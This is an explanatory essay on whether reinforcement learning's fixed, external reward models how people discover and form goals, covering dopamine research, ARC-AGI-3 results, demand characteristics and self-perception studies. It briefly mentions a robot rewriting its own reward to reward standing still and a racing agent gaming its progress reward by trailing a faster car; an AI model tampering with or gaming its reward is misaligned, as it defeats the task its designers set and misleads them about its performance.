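# How people work out their own goals, and whether reinforcement learning's external reward is a fair model of human learning

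## What reinforcement learning assumes about reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, expressed as a number. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and race simulated cars, and since the 1990s many psychologists and neuroscientists have used it as a model of how animals and people learn. In that model, some rule assigns a reward to every outcome before learning begins, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can.

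People often start without such a rule. Someone who joins a new workplace, opens an unfamiliar board game or takes up painting has to work out, and sometimes decide, what would count as doing well. A goal in this sense is an outcome that a person has in mind, works towards and uses to judge success. To tell whether a theory built on ready-made rewards can describe learners who find or make their own goals, we need to know what the theory assumes. Much of the argument depends on the claim that reward is "external" to the learner, and people have meant quite different things by "external".

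### States, rewards and values

The standard account comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The learner, or agent, is the part of the robot that makes the decisions. Its state is the information it acts on, here only whether the battery is high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or to go back to base and recharge. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The reward function assigns +1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. A Markov decision process is a set-up like this in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state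 and action.

A robot that looked one step ahead would never recharge, because recharging earns nothing at that step while waiting at least brings in the odd can. So the agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. An endless stream of 1s, one per step, adds up to 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy.

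Reward and value can differ. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random on a grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent beside the edge, where it may lose points. Another gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a better square.

The agent does not know these values at first. It guesses, and corrects the guess by the reward prediction error:

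δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose an agent rates its present state at 0.4, acts, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state it rates at 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of the new state is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The prediction error δ is therefore 1.45 − 0.4 = 1.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1.45, raising it by 0.105 to 0.505. Without the reward, δ would have been 0.05 and the estimate would have risen by only 0.005. The update changes the value estimate V but never revises the reward r, which is an input.

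### Why the textbook puts reward outside the agent

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. It also includes the computation of reward, because that "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A can-collecting robot that could rewrite its reward function might reward itself for standing still. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still find the task hard, much as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it.

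The reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The claim is about goals in general, not just those of robots. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to Sutton in 2004. In their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not", but add that it is surprisingly flexible. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold.

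In all the textbook's examples, reward is the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve, and the designer can get it wrong. A chess program that earns points for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game, so Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the win. One of their exercises concerns a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting. It never improves, probably because a slow escape earns exactly as much as a quick one. A penalty of one point per step would make quicker escapes score higher. In both cases someone already knew the goal and the difficulty was expressing it in numbers, whereas a person who takes up painting alone has no designer to do this.

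### Why the model spread to animals and people

The model appealed to psychologists partly because it came from research on animal learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to experiments by Leon Kamin in the 1960s. Kamin found that once rats had learned that one cue predicts an outcome, they learned little about a second cue presented alongside it. Pairing a cue with an outcome was evidently not enough for learning, and the outcome also had to be at least partly unexpected. In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto's algorithm turned this idea into a rule that works from moment to moment.

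Researchers then found something very like reinforcement learning's reward prediction error in the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

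The formula for δ gives the same pattern. If the juice counts as a reward of 1 and we ignore discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 in an untrained monkey, which predicts nothing. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the light. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't.

Later groups replicated the finding in other species and with other recording methods, and a causal test also supported it. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, causing the rats to learn about a cue that Kamin's effect would otherwise have kept them from learning about.

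The simple version has not held up so well. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call it "probably too simple". Dopamine also ramps up as animals approach a reward, responds to sensory and motor features, and influences which action an animal selects. They think a more general notion of prediction error can explain all of this, but that other findings seem to need a different kind of explanation. Dudhabhate and Costa point to studies in which dopamine supports learning without any reinforcement, and expect the field to either greatly improve the framework or abandon it. The dispute continues. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, measured dopamine in mice while changing how well a cue predicted an outcome. A commentary, *what dopamine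 teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interprets their results as support for the original learning rule, if the error is calculated from what the animal believes about the task.

However that is resolved, the evidence bears on the prediction error, δ, much more than on the reward, r. Schultz and colleagues' model requires the neurons to have access to some measure of reward, which juice provided in the experiment. They acknowledged that this was a simplification for animals, because a stimulus's reward value varies with the animal's internal state and experience, whereas in engineered systems design goals determine what counts as reward. The monkeys learned when to expect juice, but the model does not explain why juice was worth having.

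### Three meanings of "external"

For Sutton and Barto, reward is external to the agent, which is only the part of a learner that makes the choices. They reject the everyday sense, in which an external reward comes from outside the body, like food, money or praise. They write that rewards are presumably computed inside the bodies of natural and artificial learners, and their slides add that a whole animal would consist of many such agents and other components. Their account is therefore consistent with people enjoying a crossword with nobody watching, or valuing water more after a run, though both facts count against the everyday sense.

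Sutton and Barto assert that reward lies outside the learner's control, in the sense that the learner can't change it arbitrarily. Evidence against this would have to show that people can set their own rewards by deciding to. Suppose two people turn over cards, one having chosen to look for red and the other for black. If the same red card worked as a success for the first and a failure for the second, and each learned from it accordingly, they would control some of the reward computation. A defender could reply that each person contains two agents, one that chooses the target and another that pursues it, and the textbook does allow several agents in one robot. But the agent that chooses would still need a reward of its own, and the same question would arise about whether it controls that reward. Whatever control people have is likely to be partial rather than arbitrary, since hardly anyone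 can turn a failed exam into a triumph by deciding that it was one.

Reward can also be external in the sense that the rule for assigning it is *fixed before learning starts*. A fixed rule can still make food worth more to a hungry person, provided hunger is part of the state, and Sutton and Barto count mental conditions such as uncertainty or surprise as states. Changing appetites are therefore no objection to a fixed rule. A better objection would be that people can come to care about something that had no worth to them at the outset, or begin a task without knowing what it is for and form a view from the instructions, the layout and what other people are doing. A fixed rule can always be made to fit such cases by including the person's whole history in the state, but the reward function then just lists whatever the person came to care about, and could not have predicted any of it.

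The rule that determines what a person finds rewarding can change without the person controlling the change, as when someone gradually acquires a taste for coffee without choosing to. A person can also choose the rule and then keep it fixed, as when a runner freely picks a target time in the morning and treats it as settled throughout the race.

Most experiments and most software build in the assumption that reward is fixed. In the monkey studies, the experimenters decided beforehand that juice would follow the lever. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, reviews some well-known software successes and finds that each used a hand-written reward. For Go it was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero the rest of the time. For the video game Dota, experts at OpenAI combined several signals from the game and weighted them by their own sense of what mattered; an agent rewarded only for winning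 and losing trained about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers rewarded their racing agent for progress around the track, and it learned to sit behind a faster car and collect reward without risking a crash. They then added a reward for overtaking. The researchers, not the agent, developed the idea of what counted as good driving over the project, by watching the agent drive.

### Intrinsic motivation and intrinsic reward

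The word "intrinsic" can also cause confusion, because psychology and machine learning use it differently. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, as when a child draws because she likes drawing rather than only to get a sticker. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is a number the agent computes for itself, such as a bonus that grows when its prediction of the next sensory input fails. Although the agent computes this bonus, a programmer normally writes the formula before training begins, and the agent cannot alter it.

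A bonus for surprise also doesn't behave much like human curiosity. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* gives the example of the night sky, which is about as predictable as anything people see but has held astronomers' attention for millennia. Another example is a stone that bleeds in a steady stream. After a day or two the bleeding would no longer be surprising, so an agent built to seek surprise would lose interest, while a scientist would grow more puzzled by the day. These are thought experiments, and the post acknowledges that some other formula might capture the wish for an explanation. But they make it risky to assume that an agent's intrinsic reward models human intrinsic motivation just because both are called "intrinsic".

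### The complaint that reward is presumed

The same post discusses a broader objection, which it also credits to Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, that rewards do not come from the world. An animal receives sensory signals and has to infer from them what has happened and whether it was good, so the reward mechanism belongs in the model of the agent. Part of this objection concerns where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto already place the reward computation inside the body, and moving a fixed rule from one side of the boundary to the other changes none of the equations. The claim that reward is *inferred* is a more serious challenge, because an inference can be mistaken and a learner can revise it after learning more, but the update rule has no step for such a revision.

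Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects on practical grounds. Most research in the field assumes that a meaningful reward is available to the agent at every moment, in any environment it might enter. That was tolerable while people built the environments, "but, we do not program the world". Mathewson therefore separates the usual problem of how to maximise a given reward efficiently from what he calls the Reward Problem, which is where the reward comes from. He does see an advantage in keeping reward in the environment, since it lets researchers compare different agents by the same measure.

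His answer is that rewards come from humans, who write them as code, demonstrate the behaviour they want, or rank what the agent does, and he invites readers to point out exceptions. This answer is usable for engineers, but it is circular as a theory of human learning, because those humans must first have worked out what they want. Evolution and bodily need explain some of what people want, but they don't explain how a newcomer to a board game works out what counts as winning.

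## How people work out the goal of an unfamiliar task

People work out the goal of an unfamiliar task by starting with expectations about what such tasks are for, using cues in the task to judge which goals are likely, and acting to test the likeliest ones. For example, someone who opens a board game with no rulebook can usually make a fair guess at the aim. They can expect the game to have a winner, because most games do. A track with a marked square at one end suggests a race, and a heap of tokens suggests collecting. They then make a move that would serve the likeliest aim, and think again if the result doesn't fit.

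### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this process exact:

P(goal | cue) = P(cue | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(cue)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability a person gives a candidate goal before noticing the cue. P(cue | goal) is the likelihood, the chance of finding that cue if the candidate were the goal. P(cue) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the candidates' updated probabilities add up to 1.

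Suppose a computer game opens with no instructions. The player controls a small square on a board that also contains an empty box, some scattered dots and a roaming creature. From experience with other games, the player considers three possible goals: reach the box (prior 0.6), collect the dots (0.3), or avoid the creature until time runs out (0.1). The player then notices that the box is exactly the size of the square. A designer might well match the sizes if the box were the destination, so the likelihood is 0.5. The designer would have less reason to match them if the goal were to collect the dots (0.2) or to survive (0.1). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.01, which add up to 0.37. Dividing each product by 0.37 gives updated probabilities of 0.81 for the box, 0.16 for the dots and 0.03 for survival.

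Now the player moves the square into the box and nothing happens. The chance of this is perhaps 0.05 if the box is the goal, since the player might have to use a hidden switch first, and 1 if the goal is something else. The same arithmetic now gives 0.18 for the box, 0.71 for the dots and 0.12 for survival, so the dots have become the most likely goal although the player hasn't touched one yet.

An action is informative only if its expected result differs between the candidate goals. The formula is also limited because it divides probability only among the goals already on the list. A player who has never thought of arranging the dots in a pattern gives that goal a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. People have to come up with new candidates by some other means. The formula describes what the evidence supports, but people don't need to do the calculation, and they may approximate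 it well or badly.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a princess to reach, and made versions that worked identically but looked different. When they made the objects unrecognisable, people took about twice as long to finish, while a reinforcement learning program did about as well as before. When they also disguised which parts of the screen were objects, people took many times longer than in the original game. Expecting a scene to contain distinct objects worth visiting helped people more than knowing what a key or a ladder is for.

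In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues found that people learned unfamiliar Atari games within minutes, whereas the deep reinforcement learning programs of the time needed hundreds of hours of play.

Neither experiment isolates goal inference. A player who recognises a ladder knows how to climb as well as where to go, and Atari games display a score, which reveals much of what the designer wanted. A better test would remove the score, the instructions and the familiar pictures but keep a definite goal for players to find.

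### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 games built this way. The foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence for AI, made 25 of the games public and keeps the rest private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player has a few keys, an undo button or a mouse click, and nothing on the board moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. Later levels add or combine rules. The player sees when a level is complete, but nobody explains the rules or what completes it.

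The designers limited themselves to what they call core knowledge, which covers objects, simple geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things act with intent. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The foundation keeps each game's descriptive name secret because it might reveal the goal.

People and AI models get the same short prompt, which includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." So players know they should try to win, but they have to find out what winning consists of.

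To calibrate the games, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the foundation's paper on the benchmark reports 486. Each participant got about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved, and had one attempt at each game.

The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans". This means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed every level, not that a typical person solves every game. ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) were full solves. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two out of 14 solved another. The foundation also revised or dropped games that too few people could solve, so the 100% partly results from selection.

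Most people seem to complete at least one level even in games they fail to finish, which suggests that most failures aren't failures to find a goal at the start. ARC Prize's table gives the results of all 50 plays of five of the public games. Players solved the whole game in 28 plays, completed at least one level but not the whole game in 15, and completed no levels in seven. However, players may complete a level by luck, and a later level can require something new.

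### What players say while they play

A record of moves can't show what a player is trying to do. Someone who pushes a block repeatedly may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or persisting in a mistake. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked paid volunteers to play the public games while saying everything that went through their minds. Their October 2026 dataset contains 144 successful runs by 64 people, with about 137,000 actions matched to speech.

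The researchers used a language model to label each action by its purpose, and checked samples of the labels themselves. People were pursuing a goal or subgoal in 47.2% of actions, gathering information in 9.1%, and doing both at once in 28.4%. The remaining 15% or so fell outside these categories. As an example of doing both, one player in a game about connecting shapes tried a connection to "try and see what happens". Either the move would make progress or the player would learn something from it. Pure exploration was much rarer than this mixture, which suggests that people don't usually finish working out a task before they start trying to succeed at it.

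Of the actions people took to get information, 49.2% tested a specific idea, 40.6% explored something unfamiliar with no particular idea in mind, and 9.8% followed up a surprise. One player drew a yellow pattern, thinking it would teleport the character, and ended up somewhere unexpected. After trying other patterns, the player proposed that the character's size mattered.

Players expressed uncertainty about a level's goal 57 times. In 36 of those cases, the player had at least one candidate goal in mind. In the other 21, the player mentioned none, though some may have had an idea without voicing it. Bayes' rule alone can't represent having no candidates, because it has to be applied to a list of them.

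Players sometimes identified a goal before anything had confirmed it. In a maze game, one player had recognised a green spot as the destination by the 14th action and reached it at the 23rd. But Liu and colleagues found that players understood a game's rules, including its goals, before those rules first took effect in only 57 of 1,425 cases (4.0%). Players discovered most rules by encountering their effects, and often understood them much later.

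In about a quarter of the runs, players also drew on knowledge from outside the game, even though the designers had kept familiar pictures out. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe from *Super Mario* and gave up the idea when it didn't behave like one.

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, examined a game in which the exit opens only when a figure called the key matches a figure at the exit. Stepping on certain tiles turns the key or changes its colour or shape. In nine of 18 human runs, the player turned the key more than once before going to the exit. In one of these runs, the player had already matched the key, then undid the match by stepping back onto the tile.

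By contrast, in one run a small language model got the key to match, wrongly concluded that it had collected the tile, and went straight to the exit. The exit would have opened whether the tile was a collectable item or a switch, so reaching it couldn't reveal the mistake, though stepping on the tile again would have. The researchers suggest that a drive to understand may explain why people went back, but acknowledge that the recordings don't establish a motive. A player might also have turned the key again by accident or for fun.

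### How far the think-aloud evidence goes

Liu and colleagues kept only the runs in which a player finished the game. This excludes people who settled on a wrong goal and never recovered, who would show how goal inference fails. The researchers recorded only 15 firmly held false beliefs about the rules, 11 of which the players later corrected. That low number may reflect who is in the sample as much as how well people reason.

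The researchers also prompted the behaviour they were studying by telling players that the goal was unknown and that they should "infer what the goal might be" and try to win. The study therefore doesn't show that people look for a hidden goal when nobody has mentioned one. Players knew that the researchers cared more about detailed speech than about speed, and they saw a reminder after about ten seconds of silence. They may have explored more, or explained themselves more, than they would have otherwise.

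Liu and colleagues made the same measurements on 119 successful runs by language models. The models were uncertain about a level's goal on 83 occasions and had a candidate goal in mind on 79 of them, a much higher proportion than for people. They also understood a rule before it took effect more often than people did, in roughly 7% to 11% of cases, and seldom explored without a hypothesis. But models write out their reasoning at length while people leave much unsaid, and the researchers did not match the models for computing budget or for how much of their reasoning was public. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that people and models both guess ahead, test their guesses and revise them, not that models are better at it.

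### From under 1% to 100%

The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level. An AI with a very low score may therefore have completed a few levels slowly.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on its private games, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%. These models had no tools and carried only their latest reply from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's staff later read 160 replays of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Their analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes models that abandoned a correct hypothesis or held on to a wrong one.

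Much of the problem behind the early scores was the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its memory, rather than a failure to infer goals. A player who forgets what happened ten moves ago will struggle to work out a goal, however good its guesses are. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a model did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.0 pictures of the board and a searchable record of everything it had seen, and its score on the public games rose from 40.68 to 100.

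In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's private games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, with this fuller memory, the model used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, also with the fuller memory. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

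These results show that a machine can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, with no instructions beyond "win", in fewer moves than most people need. The ability to discover a hidden goal that somebody else has set is therefore not what makes human goals distinctive.

It is less clear how much of the difficulty lies in finding the goal. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 70 text games whose rules and winning conditions are hidden. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. When the researchers told it the rules and winning conditions, but gave no advice on strategy, it won 69. It also almost stopped using the practice mode that many of the games offer for experiments. So nearly all of its difficulty lay in discovering the rules and winning conditions, rather than in planning. But because the researchers revealed both together, we can't tell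 how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the rules and how much from not knowing the goal. Revealing only one of them would help to separate the two.

ARC Prize points out that its games have deterministic, closed-ended goals. Each level has one winning condition, and the game signals when a player meets it. Many human tasks have neither feature. A new employee may find that two managers want different things, and someone decorating a room gets no signal when it is finished. Success at ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't guarantee success at interpreting a person's request. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wanted.

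### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Outside such games, people often get their most useful clue to a task's purpose from another person. Psychologists learned this partly from a problem with their own experiments. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne argued that participants try to work out what a study is about and then behave as it seems to require. He called the cues they use demand characteristics, which include the instructions, the equipment, the experimenter's manner and whatever people have heard about the study beforehand.

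Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants a huge stack of sheets covered in additions and told them to keep working until he came back. After several hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. In another version, people had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still carried on for hours, and when Orne asked them about it, they said it must be a test of endurance or something similar.

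Tearing up the sheets destroyed the only visible product of the work, so the participants were very unlikely to be adding numbers just to get correct sums. They seem to have assumed that a scientist would have a reason for the task, and to have come up with one themselves. They may have persisted partly out of obedience, and they may have made up some of their explanations afterwards. Even so, a researcher who thought their goal was to add numbers would have misunderstood what they were doing.

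People also interpret ordinary questions by assuming that whatever the speaker includes is there for a reason, which psychologists call conversational inference. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked Germans how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose from the lower end, between 0 and 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent points, between −5 and 0. Respondents apparently took the negative numbers to mean that the researchers were asking about failure, and not just about a lack of success.

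Children also have to work out the goal of an unfamiliar task. In a test by Jean Piaget, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters, asks whether they contain the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Many young children then say that the longer row has more. McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974), in *Conservation Accidents*, had a naughty teddy bear disturb the row instead, and far more four- to six-year-olds gave the right answer. When an adult deliberately changes something and repeats a question, a child may reasonably conclude that the adult wants to hear about the change. Critics have replied that the bear may have distracted the children from the counters, so the result doesn't prove that they understood number all along. But it does show that an apparent failure at a task can depend on what someone thinks the task is.

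Even in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, a few participants pursued a different goal from the one the foundation intended. They raced through the games, abandoning the hard ones to look for easy ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the incentives and excluded their sessions. But each solved game earned $5, whatever its difficulty, so it was sensible to conclude that the session rewarded looking for easy games.

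### What this means for external reward

A defender of the reinforcement learning model can point out that ARC-AGI-3 has the kind of reward the model assumes. Completing a level could count as +1 and everything else as zero. This reward is external in the sense that the designers fixed the rule before anyone started to play and players can't change it. Players don't know the rule, but the model doesn't require them to, because Sutton and Barto's agent only needs to receive the rewards.

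But players have a goal before they have received any reward. An agent that starts with a value of zero for every state has a reward prediction error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 at every step until it completes a level, so it learns nothing and has no reason to prefer one action to another. The ARC Prize Foundation calculated that random play completes the first level of the game with the key and the exit once in 355 attempts. The foundation's limit for levels in general was one success in 10,000. The six people whose recordings of that first level Aioanei and colleagues analysed finished it in 13 to 39 actions.

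Designers can help the agent by rewarding it for something other than winning. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, used reinforcement learning to find actions that changed the screen, in the hope of stumbling on a solution. A reward for changing the screen is intrinsic in the machine learning sense and leads the agent to explore, but changing the screen is a different goal from winning.

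A better defence is that people don't start with values of zero. They have played other games, and a box that looks like a destination has a high value because similar boxes have led to success before. This explains why a player heads for the box at once, but it explains what happens next less well. If the agent in the earlier example starts with a value of 0.81 for reaching the box and 0.16 for collecting the dots, then reaches the box and gets nothing, its prediction error is −0.81. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the box falls to 0.73, still far above the value of the dots. The agent would have to fail at the box 16 times before the dots looked better.

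A higher learning rate would make the agent give up sooner, but the value of the dots would stay at 0.16 because the agent hasn't tried them. For someone reasoning about goals, however, the failure at the box is evidence *for* the dots and raises their probability to 0.71. An experiment could look for this difference. If people switch to an untried alternative with new confidence after a single failure, they are doing more than correcting the value of the thing they tried.

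Reinforcement learning can accommodate this by treating the goal as a hidden part of the state. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate goal, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers have long used such models for problems in which an agent can't observe everything that matters. The reward rule is still fixed and outside the agent's control, so the external-reward model still works for tasks with a hidden but definite goal. However, the explanation of how people learn now depends on the candidate goals and their prior probabilities rather than on the reward. A programmer supplies these for a program, but people who are stuck, like the players who couldn't name a single possible goal, have to think of new candidates themselves.

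The extended model also assumes that players value completing a level. That was a safe assumption in these experiments because the researchers asked people to win and paid them to take part. Some players may have wanted the money and others may have become absorbed in the puzzle, but their moves could look the same in both cases.

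## How people read their own motives, and what outside rewards do to them

People don't always know whether they played a game for the money or for the puzzle, so asking them isn't always a reliable way to find out. Since the 1960s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people work out some of their own motives the way they work out other people's, by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. If people treat payment as one of those circumstances, and so as a clue to what they want, paying someone for a task may do more than add to the reward they already get from it.

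### Self-perception theory

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1967. He argued that people's feelings are often too faint or ambiguous for them to know what they want, so they rely on the evidence an outsider would use. A woman who notices that she has spent three evenings on a jigsaw may conclude that she likes jigsaws more than she had thought. An outsider would also consider what pressure she was under, because the three evenings would reveal little about her tastes if a toy company had paid her to finish the jigsaw.

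Bem did not put this in terms of probability, but Bayes' rule shows how it would work. Suppose the woman starts with a probability of 0.5 that she enjoys jigsaws. Without pay, the chance that she carries on is 0.8 if she enjoys them and 0.2 if she doesn't, so carrying on raises the probability to 0.8. Good pay makes her behaviour almost useless as evidence, without making the jigsaw any duller. The chances become 0.95 and 0.9, so the same three evenings raise the probability that she enjoys jigsaws only to 0.51.

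Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. In his view, $1 was too little to justify a lie, so the students who got it eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. An observer would assume that a student paid $20 praised the tasks for the money, but would guess that a student paid $1 partly meant it. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them how the students felt, they guessed that those paid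 $1 had enjoyed the tasks more.

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts much of this but finds two faults with Bem's account. Other experiments have detected the discomfort that Bem thought his explanation didn't need. Bem also held that only people's perception of their desires changes, but after choosing between two similarly attractive objects, such as a toaster and a radio, people pick the chosen one more often in future. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of the evidence from such choices may be misleading. A choice can reveal a preference that an imprecise first rating missed, so a second rating will move towards the choice even if the preference never changed. In an experiment Cushman cites that avoids this problem, researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations,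 and people came to like the one they thought they had chosen.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to separate what people chose from what they thought they had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

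The participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including the switches they reported noticing only afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. Switches between faces that looked quite different were no easier to notice than switches between similar ones. People with no time limit did somewhat better than those who had two or five seconds.

Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between people's reasons for choices they had made and for choices they hadn't. Some participants invented a reason, citing a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Others preserved traces of their original reason by describing the face they had really picked, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. Most explanations were too vague to classify either way.

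Hall (2010) reports a similar result with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson's group asked people to choose between the same faces again. People tended to pick the face they had been misled into thinking they preferred.

These results show that a person can sincerely and confidently give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. They don't show that people have no preferences. Little depends on which of two strangers looks nicer, but an employee who asked for one job and got another would notice. Still, the results make it risky to rely on what people say when testing a theory of motivation, which is partly why the experiments on payment measure what people do.

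### Can a made-up reason be useful?

Cushman argues that inventing reasons for one's actions has a function. In his account, a person who rationalises an action constructs beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. This can be useful because much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than reasoning. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the behaviour they produce often contains information the person doesn't consciously have.

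One of Cushman's examples is a woman who recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be venomous. If she asks herself why she recoiled, she may conclude that snakes are dangerous. That belief did not cause her reaction, but it is true and will help her plan. She might also form a general wish to avoid snakes. Another example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain kinds of seafood during pregnancy and nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but many mothers avoid them only because it is the rule. A mother who decides that the seafood must be harmful can work out for herself that she shouldn't give it to her baby either.

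Bem's jigsaw puzzler tries to find out what she already wants, whereas Cushman's woman acquires a new desire, so his theory describes one way people could get new goals. The inference still has to be plausible. Recoiling would also make sense if snakes shot crossbows, but the prior probability of that is negligible. Cushman therefore compares rationalisation to inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would best explain it.

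Habits are a harder case for him because people form habits and beliefs from the same experiences, so a habit may add nothing to what a person already believes. He answers that memories fade faster than habits. Someone may keep avoiding a restaurant long after forgetting the bad meal, and could recover a useful belief by asking why.

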